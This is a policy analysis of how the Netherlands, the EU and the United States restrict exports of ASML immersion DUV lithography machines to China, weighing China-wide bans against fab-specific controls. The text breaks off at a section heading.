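# Preventing the diversion of immersion DUV lithography machines in China: China-wide bans and fab-specific restrictions

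## What immersion DUV machines do and how they can be diverted

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines print the circuit patterns of computer chips onto silicon discs. They use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* (2026) puts ASML's market share at an estimated 98.7 percent and its deliveries at about 130 machines in a typical year. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China its more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light. Immersion DUV machines are therefore the best that Chinese chipmakers can buy, and they have used them to make chips good enough for artificial intelligence.

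*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that export controls bar sales of the newest immersion machines to all of China, but bar sales of somewhat older ones only to particular organisations. Lawful and barred buyers of the older machines operate in the same country, sometimes in the same city, so a machine sold to a lawful buyer may end up making chips for a barred one. The dispute is over how much diversion these rules allow, and whether a countrywide ban would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

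### Printing a layer

A modern chip is a stack of perhaps sixty patterned layers. For each layer, the factory (a "fab") coats a silicon wafer 300 mm across with a light-sensitive film. The lithography machine, or scanner, then projects a pattern onto the film from a master plate called a mask or reticle. Other equipment etches the pattern into the material underneath.

Raaijmakers (2021), reporting on a talk by the ASML engineer Bart Paarhuis, describes how the scanner uses two wafer stages. On the first, one sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by as much as 1,000 nm, and another finds alignment marks. The software uses these measurements to calculate where the wafer sits and how earlier processing has warped it. The stages then swap places, which moves the measured wafer under the lens. The machine locates the mask relative to the wafer and sweeps both through the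 light, exposing one small rectangle at a time in a zigzag. At 275 wafers an hour, it finishes one about every 13 seconds.

A short formula governs how fine a line the machine can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers. It is 0.93 in the best dry machines at this wavelength, and water raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and cannot physically fall below 0.25. *Litho World & Commerce*, a 2023 article by the pseudonymous chip-industry veteran Graphien, puts the lowest usable value on an immersion machine at about 0.27. That gives a resolution of 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or between 38 and 39 nm. ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon both quote 38 nm for their current immersion machines, so resolution does not distinguish a new model from an older one.

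The 38 nm figure is the width of a single line. Each line needs a gap beside it, so the tightest pattern one exposure can print has a pitch (line plus gap) of about 76 nm. Advanced chips need smaller pitches. "7 nm" is the trade name of a chip generation, not a measurement of anything on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 article from a chip-industry research firm, puts the tightest metal pitch of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at 64 nm in its 16 nm process, 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm, all too small for a single immersion exposure.

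### Multipatterning and its price

Fabs get around the limit with multipatterning, which means building one layer in several steps. In the most direct version, the fab prints every second line, etches those lines, and then prints the missing ones in the gaps. This takes two masks and two exposures, and the second exposure has to place its lines exactly between those from the first.

In the self-aligned versions, the fab prints one set of lines and uses extra deposition and etching steps to form thin walls along their sides. Those walls become the new, denser lines. One round doubles the number of lines and two rounds quadruple it. *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, explains that quadrupling still needs only one lithography step to make the lines. But the lines come out as unbroken stripes, and the fab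 needs further exposures to cut them into the pieces of a circuit. In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, from early 2016, Harry Levinson of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries said he could make nice lines optically but worried about how many cuts he would need and where they would fall.

SemiAnalysis calculated that pitch quadrupling on an immersion machine could in theory reach the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process at a k1 of 0.391, well above the physical limit.

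One drawback of using immersion instead of EUV is that it takes more exposures. In the 2016 article, ASML projected that a 7 nm chip would need 34 lithography steps with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone. A later comparison, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), covers the process only up to the second metal layer and finds roughly 19 masks with multipatterning and about 10 with EUV. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts more than 80 lithography steps for the whole chip in its April 2026 report *The Lithography Loophole*. Only a dozen or so critical layers need double or quadruple patterning, so it estimates that each wafer takes one and a half to two times the scanner hours that TSMC spends with EUV. These figures differ mainly because they cover different parts of the process.

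The added steps also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each one is another chance to spoil the wafer. The institute cites estimates that the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and yields as little as 20 percent. A company with access to EUV machines would not choose this method, but SMIC lacked that access, and by 2022 it was selling 7 nm chips made without them.

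### Why overlay decides what a machine is good for

Overlay is how accurately a machine places each exposure on top of the last. Paarhuis explained that if two layers meet slightly off centre, the contact between them shrinks and resistance rises, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy. Multipatterning makes the problem worse because several exposures within the same layer must also line up. At a 40 nm pitch, each line is about 20 nm wide, so an error of 2.5 nm is about an eighth of the line's width.

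Manufacturers quote one overlay figure for when the same scanner makes both exposures (single-machine overlay) and another for when a wafer may go through any scanner in a set (matched-machine overlay). Fabs normally use any scanner in a set, so that production continues when one machine is busy or broken. According to Graphien, this nearly doubles the overlay error.

A fab can recover some of that accuracy by keeping a wafer's critical exposures on one scanner, running the scanner more slowly while measuring more alignment marks, or stripping and reprinting any wafer whose error is too large. All of these take machine time. Graphien estimates that a fab reprinting 30 percent of its wafers needs 30 percent more scanners. Mediocre overlay therefore makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce, but not impossible, so a legal limit on overlay would hinder their production without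 preventing it.

### The machines

Overlay improves from model to model across ASML's immersion range. The NXT:1970i (sold as the 1970Ci) came before the NXT:1980i. ASML (2015) announced the first version of the 1980i, the 1980Di, with a 10 percent gain in speed, to 275 wafers an hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* product page lists a single-machine overlay of 1.6 nm or better and a matched overlay of 2.5 nm or better. The current version, the 1980Fi, has the same matched overlay but prints 330 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page. ASML markets it for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most delicate ones.

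The NXT:2000i reduced the error to 1.4 nm, and the NXT:2050i reduced it to 1 nm at 295 wafers an hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page lists 0.9 nm on a single machine and 1.3 nm between matched machines. Its successor, the NXT:2150i, is now on sale. One of the legal thresholds falls between the 1980i and the 2000i, which differ by only 0.2 nm.

Nikon's nearest equivalent to the 1980i is the NSR-S625E. Its overlay is 1.7 nm on one machine and 2.5 nm between matched machines, according to Nikon's *NSR-S625E* page. Nikon's better machines, the S635E and S636E, reach 2.1 nm between matched machines. Nikon notes that it may not export any of them without authorisation under Japanese law.

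China has begun to build its own immersion DUV machines. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, cites a *Financial Times* report that SMIC has been testing one from the state-backed start-up Yuliangsheng since September 2025. The first Chinese-made units are going to fabs for validation, but nobody has published their overlay or throughput. Without those two numbers, it is hard to judge how useful the machines would be in production, even if they can reach 7 nm by multipatterning, as claimed.

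### What one machine is worth

A machine that prints 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of a year makes about 2.4 million exposures. The American Enterprise Institute uses this figure and correctly calls it a theoretical ceiling, since it allows no time for repairs, mask changes or waiting for wafers.

If a 7 nm wafer needs 34 immersion exposures, the number of steps ASML gives, a machine running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour could make at most about 71,000 wafers a year. Breakdowns lower that only slightly, since ASML claims uptime above 97 percent for the 1980Di. The larger reduction comes from machines processing fewer wafers in a real working day than their hourly rating implies. The NXT:2000i is rated at 275 wafers an hour, or 6,600 a day, but ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page gives its record as 4,600. At that record pace for 97 percent of the year, a machine would make about 1.6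 million exposures, enough for 48,000 wafers a year, or 4,000 a month.

The number of good chips also depends on yield, the share that work. The largest chip that the lens can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, and by simple geometry about 60 whole ones fit on a wafer. If one in five works, as in the low estimate for SMIC's harder 5 nm process, 48,000 wafers give about 575,000 good chips. If half work, they give about 1.4 million. For comparison, the institute puts the 2026 target of Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, at 1.6 million logic dies (individual chips cut from the wafer).

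These inputs are uncertain. The 34 steps are a ten-year-old projection from a company with a commercial interest in EUV, and a process with fewer steps would let each scanner produce more chips. Reprinting, slower running and the ordinary layers that also need immersion would reduce output, perhaps by a good deal. Output also depends on whether the rest of the fab can keep up with the scanner. Still, one machine could produce on the order of hundreds of thousands of large chips a year, so even a handful of diverted machines would matter.

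### Five routes of diversion

Diversion here means that a machine, part or service reaches a user or use for which the exporting government did not permit its sale. It can happen in five ways.

One form of diversion is relocation, in which a fab that is allowed to own a machine passes it to one that is not, either within the same company or outside it. CNAS writes that barred firms can obtain equipment illegally from unrestricted ones. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC alone had more than a hundred DUV machines, enough to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm if the company rearranged them. It also treated the machines of a dozen other Chinese chipmakers as a possible reserve. The estimate covers what relocation could achieve and is not evidence that it has happened.

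In a change of use, a fab diverts a machine without moving it. For example, the fab tells the seller that it will make 28 nm chips, then later runs 7 nm wafers through the same scanner. Outsiders have little evidence of how the machines are used, and SemiAnalysis remarked that Western governments do not know which generation of chip Chinese fabs make with the DUV machines they already have.

A front buyer hides the real customer from the start. An unrestricted company orders the machine, and a restricted company gets the machine or its output. The machine may later be relocated, but the deception begins before delivery, so a careful check of the buyer could in principle catch it.

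Shipping a machine to a buyer in a third country, who then sends it on to China, conceals its destination. The machine may also be shipped in pieces. The American Enterprise Institute takes this risk seriously, but adds that assembling a scanner from separate components is far harder than buying a whole one.

The last route is for the seller to ship a machine that the rules allow, and for new parts or software to lift its performance past the limit after delivery. ASML designed its range to be upgradable. In 2015 it said that every 1970Ci could be upgraded in the field to the level of a 1980Di, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page now says that any NXT machine can be upgraded to the latest technology. In 2023, Graphien expected that ASML might comply with tighter rules by shipping 1980Di machines with software that throttled their overlay, and someone could later remove that restriction.

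Much of what critics call a loophole is lawful sale, not diversion. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024 went to China, and says that ASML shipped them legally. If a fab bought a scanner when no rule, licence condition or signed declaration limited its use, using it to print 7 nm chips today is not diversion. The distinction matters because inspectors and prosecutors can act only against a breach, and stopping lawful sales requires a change in the law. The fact that a Chinese fab produces advanced chips does not by itself show whether a breach took place.

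### The kinds of control

A China-wide ban covers every buyer in the country. The exporting country's government either prohibits the export or requires a licence that it normally refuses. The exporter needs to establish only where the machine is going, not what kind of fab will receive it.

Governments that use licensing to refuse exports usually do so through a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Officials keep some discretion, so a presumption of denial is a little weaker than a prohibition.

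The Entity List is a list of foreign organisations kept by the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it. A company that is not on the list, such as a newly founded one, can buy anything that other rules don't forbid.

An end-use rule applies to a facility because of what it does, regardless of who owns it. The American threshold for logic chips is production at 16/14 nm or finer. Such a rule covers fabs that officials have not listed, but the seller has to know what the buyer makes to apply it, and often the main evidence is what the buyer says.

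The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, or containing chips made that way. The rule could apply to ASML's machines partly because Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary, makes their light sources. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute both favor using the rule against Dutch machines only if US diplomacy with the Dutch government fails.

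## The China-wide ban on the newest immersion machines

Since the start of 2024, ASML has in practice been unable to sell Chinese chipmakers its newest immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The Dutch government blocked these sales through a regulation that does not mention China.

### From the EUV refusal to the 2023 regulation

The ban on immersion machines had a precedent in EUV. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+. The refusal covered every company in China. Because it stopped the first sale, no Chinese fab had a lawfully bought EUV machine that it could sell, lend or move. By the time of the later ban on immersion machines, Chinese fabs had already lawfully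 bought some.

In October 2022 the United States greatly expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment. Those controls alone could not determine whether China could keep buying immersion machines, because only Dutch and Japanese companies make them. SemiAnalysis quoted ASML as saying that, as a European company with limited US technology in its systems, it could keep shipping everything except EUV machines from the Netherlands. The US government could have tried to assert jurisdiction anyway, but it chose to negotiate.

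In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that SemiAnalysis described as verbal and extremely limited. The only lithography machines it covered were immersion machines, and nobody had said how far back it would reach. It did not cover replacement parts or photoresist, a light-sensitive film that comes almost entirely from Japanese companies.

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, set out her plans in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). She wanted to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries and preserve the Dutch lead in the technology. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common lists of goods to control.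 But the group decides by consensus, and Russia, as a member, could block the proposal. So the Netherlands would draw up a national list, which she promised to keep as precise as possible, even "surgical".

She did not say which models she meant by the "most advanced" immersion machines. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls*, ASML correctly took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models.

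### Where the line falls

The government published the rule, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in its official gazette on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It bans exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer is listed if it meets two conditions.

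One condition is a resolution of 45 nm or less. The regulation uses the formula from the previous section but fixes k1 at 0.25, its physical minimum:

immersion machine: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm

best dry machine: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 = 51.9 nm

This covers ASML's whole current immersion range but not the dry machines. The other condition, a single-machine overlay of 1.50 nm or less, separates the newer immersion machines from the older ones. The regulation calls this measure "dedicated chuck overlay" (the chuck holds the wafer). The NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, needs a licence, while the NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, did not need one under this rule.

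The 1.50 nm threshold works well for sorting one manufacturer's machines, but chipmaking does not change abruptly at that value. The regulation also covers specially designed parts and the software and technical knowledge needed to develop, make or use the machines, so an exporter cannot avoid it just by shipping a scanner in pieces.

The 2023 rule had a gap inside Europe. Baker McKenzie (2023), an international law firm, noted that transfers from the Netherlands to other EU countries needed no licence. The rule would not obviously apply to a scanner that was then exported from one of those countries. Schreinemacher had told parliament that she was not sure other member states would copy the Dutch list, since few of them had any such equipment to export.

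The EU dealt with this on 15 November 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) took effect and revised the EU's common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters in every member state now need a licence for the newest immersion machines. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update included controls that EU members supported but the international groups could not unanimously agree on. This got around the obstacle Schreinemacher had described in 2023. The Dutch government then removed the newest machines from its national list but kept the somewhat older immersion machines on it, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

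The Commission revised the common list again in November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by the trade-software company AEB, mentions additions for EUV lithography and EUV masks but no change for immersion machines.

### A ban made of licence decisions

The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the rule "country-neutral", so ASML needs the same licence to send an NXT:2050i to Taiwan as to Shanghai. In each application, ASML must name the final destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs officials can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the machine is for. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said the government would grant or deny applications case by case.

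So the ban on China results from officials' decisions on export licences. *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, said it was no secret that people expected officials to refuse licences for Chinese customers.

ASML could still lawfully deliver the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i for some months after the rule took effect. The government had licensed shipments of both machines for 2023 and partly revoked the licence only around the end of that year. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, says that the revocation affected a small number of customers in China.

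Once the refusals began, they stopped new sales. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, used sales information obtained from ASML. It found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i dropped to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. China's share of all the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

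The customers bought the next model down instead, which helps explain why the ban cost ASML little. ASML had said in June 2023 that it expected no material effect on its finances. A wider ban could cost the company more, because buyers would have no older immersion model to turn to. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales could be at risk under the MATCH Act, a US bill that would extend the restrictions.

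Licensing gives the Dutch government considerable freedom. A minister can attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy, without asking parliament for a new law. A later minister could just as easily start granting licences. The government wants to keep this flexibility. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act and said it preferred case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

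### The American and Japanese rules

A Dutch refusal would achieve less if the customer could buy from Nikon instead, so Japan has issued its own countrywide controls after American diplomacy, as the Select Committee notes. *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire's (2025) written testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the allied countrywide controls as aligned with the American ones. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and earlier worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department.

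American controls bar exports to China of more than three dozen kinds of equipment and components used only for advanced production. In December 2024 the United States extended these controls to foreign-made equipment through the foreign direct product rule. McGuire thinks a foreign company would find it nearly impossible to design around the rule, because every such machine contains an advanced chip, which nobody can make without American technology.

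But the United States exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government therefore still decides whether ASML can ship a machine to China from its factory in the Netherlands. The American extension matters more for equipment from places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, where subsidiaries of American, Dutch and Japanese companies also manufacture. McGuire says the American government acted after it learned that companies were using overseas subsidiaries to supply Chinese fabs that the parent companies could not supply themselves.

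### Why a countrywide ban should leave less to divert

McGuire told the subcommittee that countrywide controls are fairly easy to implement and create "far fewer opportunities for diversion inside China" than controls on particular companies. The Select Committee and CNAS agree. Countrywide controls reduce these opportunities because a machine that never enters China cannot move from one Chinese fab to another.

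A China-wide ban removes the risk that a permitted buyer in China will pass a machine on to a restricted fab. When a government restricts only certain fabs, any permitted buyer could do this, and the Select Committee considers such transfers likely in China. It found that state-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the five largest equipment makers' revenue there in 2024, and it argues that Chinese companies can help one another evade controls even without formal ownership ties.

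A countrywide ban also spares officials from working out what a fab is for. The same scanner can print 28 nm or 7 nm chips, so a licensing officer can infer little about the buyer's intentions from the machine alone. McGuire argues that restrictions on listed entities cannot keep up because China builds fabs so quickly and their ownership is so complicated.

A China-wide ban also moves enforcement to the point of export, where authorities deal with a few manufacturers and a modest number of machines. The Dutch government expected about 24 licence applications when its regulation began and 20 a year after that, for all the equipment it covered. In the Office of Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026), eight House members from both parties urged the secretaries of state and commerce to seek countrywide controls. They wrote that once equipment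 is in China, the US government has "extremely limited ability" to enforce rules about who uses it and how, partly because inspection visits need Chinese permission. They concluded that controls on particular entities are valuable but cannot substitute for countrywide ones.

A ban should make violations easier to prove. If no fab in China may have a certain machine, finding one there is evidence of a breach, and investigators don't have to show what kind of chip the machine was making.

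This argument rests on how the two kinds of rule are designed, and nobody has yet supported it with a measured rate of diversion. The Select Committee said it did not investigate illegal activity, and wrote only that Chinese companies "could be diverting" older machines to advanced production. CNAS describes no case of an illegal transfer. All of these advocates also want the ban extended to older machines. None of this makes the reasoning wrong, but each part of it has to be checked against the current ban, which covers only the newest machines.

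### Machines that arrived before the ban

The claim that no one in China lawfully owns a banned machine is much more accurate for EUV than for immersion. Chinese companies bought the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i until the Dutch government blocked further sales in late 2023. Those machines are still in China, and denying licenses for more of them does not stop their owners from moving them between sites or letting someone else use them.

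Machines delivered before the ban also make violations harder to prove. Suppose an inspector finds an NXT:2050i in a fab outside Shanghai. It might have been smuggled, or ASML might have delivered it lawfully in 2023. To tell which, the inspector needs its serial number and ASML's delivery records. If the records show that ASML delivered it to a different fab, the inspector must also find out whether the licence or the contract forbade the move. A machine would be strong evidence on sight only if ASML built it after the ban and no exception covered the fab.

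Whether the problem shrinks as the machines wear out depends on servicing. CNAS cites an expert who says ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and it warns that continued servicing could extend their lives to as much as 30 years. Lawfully owned machines from before the ban could then remain in China into the 2050s.

### Foreign-owned fabs

Some fabs in China belong to foreign companies, including large ones owned by TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. A strict countrywide ban would apply to them too, which would hurt companies from countries whose cooperation the United States wants.

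The US government has made exceptions for these three companies. Until the end of 2025 they had standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs. The US Commerce Department then replaced this permission with one-year licences, and approved them for 2026. The yearly renewal gives American officials a regular chance to refuse equipment that would expand or upgrade a fab.

Even with American approval, ASML would need a licence from the Dutch government to export an NXT:2000i or later immersion machine to a fab in China. The Dutch regulation allows officials to grant one if they are satisfied with the end user. The machine would then have a lawful owner in China, and an official would have to judge what the fab was going to do with it. A countrywide ban is supposed to prevent both.

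The risk of diversion is probably lower at a foreign-owned fab than with a Chinese buyer. Samsung, for example, has little reason to hand a scanner to a Chinese competitor, and doing so would put at risk its supply of equipment for fabs worldwide. The risk could rise if the owner sold the fab. The buyer would want the machines too, and a government might have little say unless it had made the licence conditional on who owned the fab. An exception for foreign owners therefore needs rules on resale as well as on use.

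### Smuggling and separate parts

All Chinese imports cross China's border, but its customs service has no reason to enforce a Dutch ban, so exporting governments have to watch every place from which a scanner could leave. ASML's customers include fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A machine in one of those fabs has already left the EU, so a later sale to China would not be an export from the Netherlands. The Dutch government can attach conditions to the original licence to make sure that a machine reaches its declared destination and stays in its proper use, but enforcing them against a foreign company years later would be harder.

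Immersion scanners are hard to smuggle. ASML ships few of them, to customers it knows well, and its engineers return to service them. A fab that diverted a machine would have to explain its absence, and the recipient would have to install it and keep it running without the usual help. A ban relies on these obstacles as well as on customs officers. The obstacles make smuggling less likely, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

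A Chinese company trying to assemble an NXT:2050i from separately bought parts would depend, as ASML does, on one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, for lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. The Select Committee quotes ASML's warning that if Zeiss stopped supplying it, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. The Chinese company could not simply order these optics, because the regulation covers specially designed parts.

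McGuire says that America's allies do not restrict the export to China of parts that are not specially designed for a banned machine, and that Chinese equipment makers continue to buy components from allied companies. Such parts could help keep an existing scanner working or help a Chinese company develop its own. This is a weakness in the controls, but getting these parts falls far short of getting a complete new ASML machine.

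### How much diversion would justify a ban?

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. The number of machines sold is McGuire's figure for ASML's immersion sales to China in 2024, and all the other values are invented.

Suppose that a government restricts only certain fabs, and that ASML sells 90 machines to permitted buyers in China. If a share d of them ends up with barred users, the number diverted is 90d. Now suppose that the government bans all sales to China, and smugglers get s machines in. The ban leaves fewer diverted machines when

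s < 90d

and the two policies are equal when d = s ÷ 90. If smugglers manage to bring in two machines, the break-even share is 2 ÷ 90, or about 2.2 percent. If more than that would have leaked from lawful buyers, the ban does better. If less would have leaked, the ban does worse even on its own terms.

The ban also stops the 90(1 − d) sales to buyers who would have obeyed the rules. The table shows the result for several invented values of d, with s fixed at two.

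| Share diverted (d) | Machines diverted without a ban | Diversions the ban prevents | Legitimate sales lost | Legitimate sales lost per diversion prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | −1.1 | 89.1 | none prevented |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 85.5 | 34 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | 81 | 12 |
| 30% | 27 | 25 | 63 | 2.5 |

At a diversion rate of 10 percent, the ban is worthwhile on this count only if preventing one diversion is worth more than losing about twelve legitimate sales. It could be, since one machine can make hundreds of thousands of large chips a year. But at 5 percent, the ban would block 34 legitimate sales for each diversion it prevents, and people who agree about the danger of diversion may disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

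The risk of diversion also accumulates over time. If each machine has a 1 percent chance of diversion every year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, which is between eight and nine of the original 90 machines. A policy could therefore look slightly worse than fab-specific restrictions in the first year but much better after a decade.

On the other hand, s would not stay fixed under a ban. A Chinese fab that can buy a machine through a friendly neighbour has little need to smuggle one. A China-wide ban would cut off the neighbour's supply and make smuggling more attractive. Some smuggling might also happen without a ban, in which case those machines should be counted on the no-ban side of the comparison.

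Neither d nor s is known. Measuring d would require tracking the permitted machines' locations and output for several years. Measuring s would require finding machines that their owners have strong reasons to hide.

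## Fab-specific restrictions on older immersion machines

Under the Dutch overlay limit of 1.50 nm, ASML could still sell the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to any fab in China. In October 2023 the US government announced that it would require a licence to send either model to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but not to other Chinese buyers. The Dutch government has since taken over the licensing, but whether a Chinese company may receive an NXT:1980i still depends on which fab will use it.

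### The American rule of October 2023

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It set two overlay ranges for immersion machines: 1.50 nm or less, which matched the Dutch limit, and above 1.50 nm up to 2.4 nm. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, checked ASML's models against these limits. The NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, and the NXT:1970Ci, at 2.0 nm, fell within the higher range. The NXT:1965Ci, at 2.5 nm, fell outside it, although it has the same lens aperture and speed as the 1970Ci.

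To apply the rule to ASML, the United States had to claim authority over machines made in the Netherlands. American export rules normally cover a foreign-made product only if American content makes up a large enough share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent in most cases, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (2024) from the think tank CSIS. BIS lowered the threshold to zero for machines in the higher overlay range. It exempted countries with an equivalent control, but the Dutch control stopped at 1.50 nm, so the exemption did not yet help ASML.

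For these older machines, the licence requirement applied only to fabs that developed or produced "advanced-node" chips. These were logic chips made at 16/14 nm or finer or with non-flat transistors, flash storage chips with 128 layers or more, and working memory (DRAM) chips made at 18 nm or finer. BIS called its method "a scalpel approach", meaning one that restricted as little trade as its military concerns allowed.

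Goujon and Kleinhans expected the Dutch government, ASML and many industry experts to object to the American threshold of 16/14 nm. Any chipmaker can produce 16/14 nm chips with immersion machines, and TSMC's first two 7 nm processes, in 2018 and 2019, used no EUV at all. In 2019, Apple sold more than 116 million phones with processors made using these processes. The critics would have preferred a threshold of 5 nm, where EUV matters much more, and thought that restrictions at 16/14 nm would inevitably be circumvented.

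But AI chips are much larger than phone chips, and a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with two TSMC-made chips, assuming that each wafer has 20 random defects and that each defect ruins one chip. About 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on a wafer, so 580 work, or 97 percent. Only 66 of Nvidia's A100 AI chips fit, so 46 work, or 70 percent. A Chinese fab could therefore make phone chips at a tolerable cost well before it could do so for AI chips. This gives the American government a reason to restrict immersion machines even for chip generations that the machines can clearly make.

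### The Dutch government takes over

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American government, for licences to export these machines. The Dutch list now matched the American overlay limits, and the Netherlands had the equivalent control that the American exception required.

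The American rule required ASML to get a licence only if a machine was going to an advanced fab. The Dutch rule that replaced it requires a licence for any export outside the EU, and officials then decide whether the buyer is acceptable. The Netherlands uses the same kind of licence for the NXT:2000i and later models, but it routinely refuses Chinese customers for those, which amounts to a China-wide ban. It refuses only some Chinese customers for the older models, so in practice the restriction on them is fab-specific.

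The Dutch system is hard to judge from outside because nobody can tell from the regulation which Chinese fabs Dutch officials will refuse. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes the Dutch and Japanese restrictions on particular buyers as misaligned with the American ones.

### Node-agnostic equipment

The United States revised its rules again in December 2024. Since 2022 it had sorted chipmaking equipment into two groups, as CSIS explains. The rules bar equipment useful only for advanced chips from all of China. They bar "node-agnostic" equipment, which fabs use for both older and newer chips, only from certain fabs and companies.

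BIS placed the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in the second group, under control number 3B993, which also covers older immersion machines that ASML no longer makes. The node-agnostic group also includes many machines used between exposures, such as etchers, deposition tools and measuring equipment. BIS chose many of the new additions to make multipatterning harder. Losing deposition and etching equipment could hold back a fab that relies on multipatterning, even if it had plenty of scanners. Government officials told CSIS that these controls would be most effective if allied countries adopted them too.

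BIS also added 140 entries to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary. BIS marked nine of the new entries and seven existing ones with "Footnote 5". For these 16 organisations, American controls extend to foreign-made equipment that contains even one chip made with American technology.

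The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains why the agency named fabs that an end-use rule already covered. Companies had found it difficult to work out which fabs were advanced and had asked the agency to identify them publicly. CSIS adds that a list of names helps the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have fewer officials to investigate what each fab makes.

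### The exemption for 33 countries

The December 2024 rules exempt 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, most other EU members, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. American officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to adopt controls like those of the Dutch and Japanese.

If one of the 16 specially marked organisations orders an NXT:1980i, ASML needs permission from the Dutch government, but not from BIS, to ship it from the Netherlands. If ASML ships the same machine from South Korea, the American rule applies. Adding more Chinese companies to the American list would not extend that rule to machines shipped from the Netherlands.

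Sales figures suggest that the seller's nationality makes a large difference. The House Select Committee on the CCP examined sales to Chinese companies that were on one of three American restricted lists at the time of sale. In 2024 the three large American equipment makers together sold these companies $786 million worth of goods and services, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron of Japan sold them $1.23 billion worth and ASML $2.98 billion.

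Almost all of these sales took place before the December rules. They include every kind of equipment, and one of the three lists restricts only investment, so they can't establish whether any seller broke the law. But they show that an American listing had much less effect on a company's Dutch and Japanese suppliers than on its American ones.

### Three ways to stop a sale

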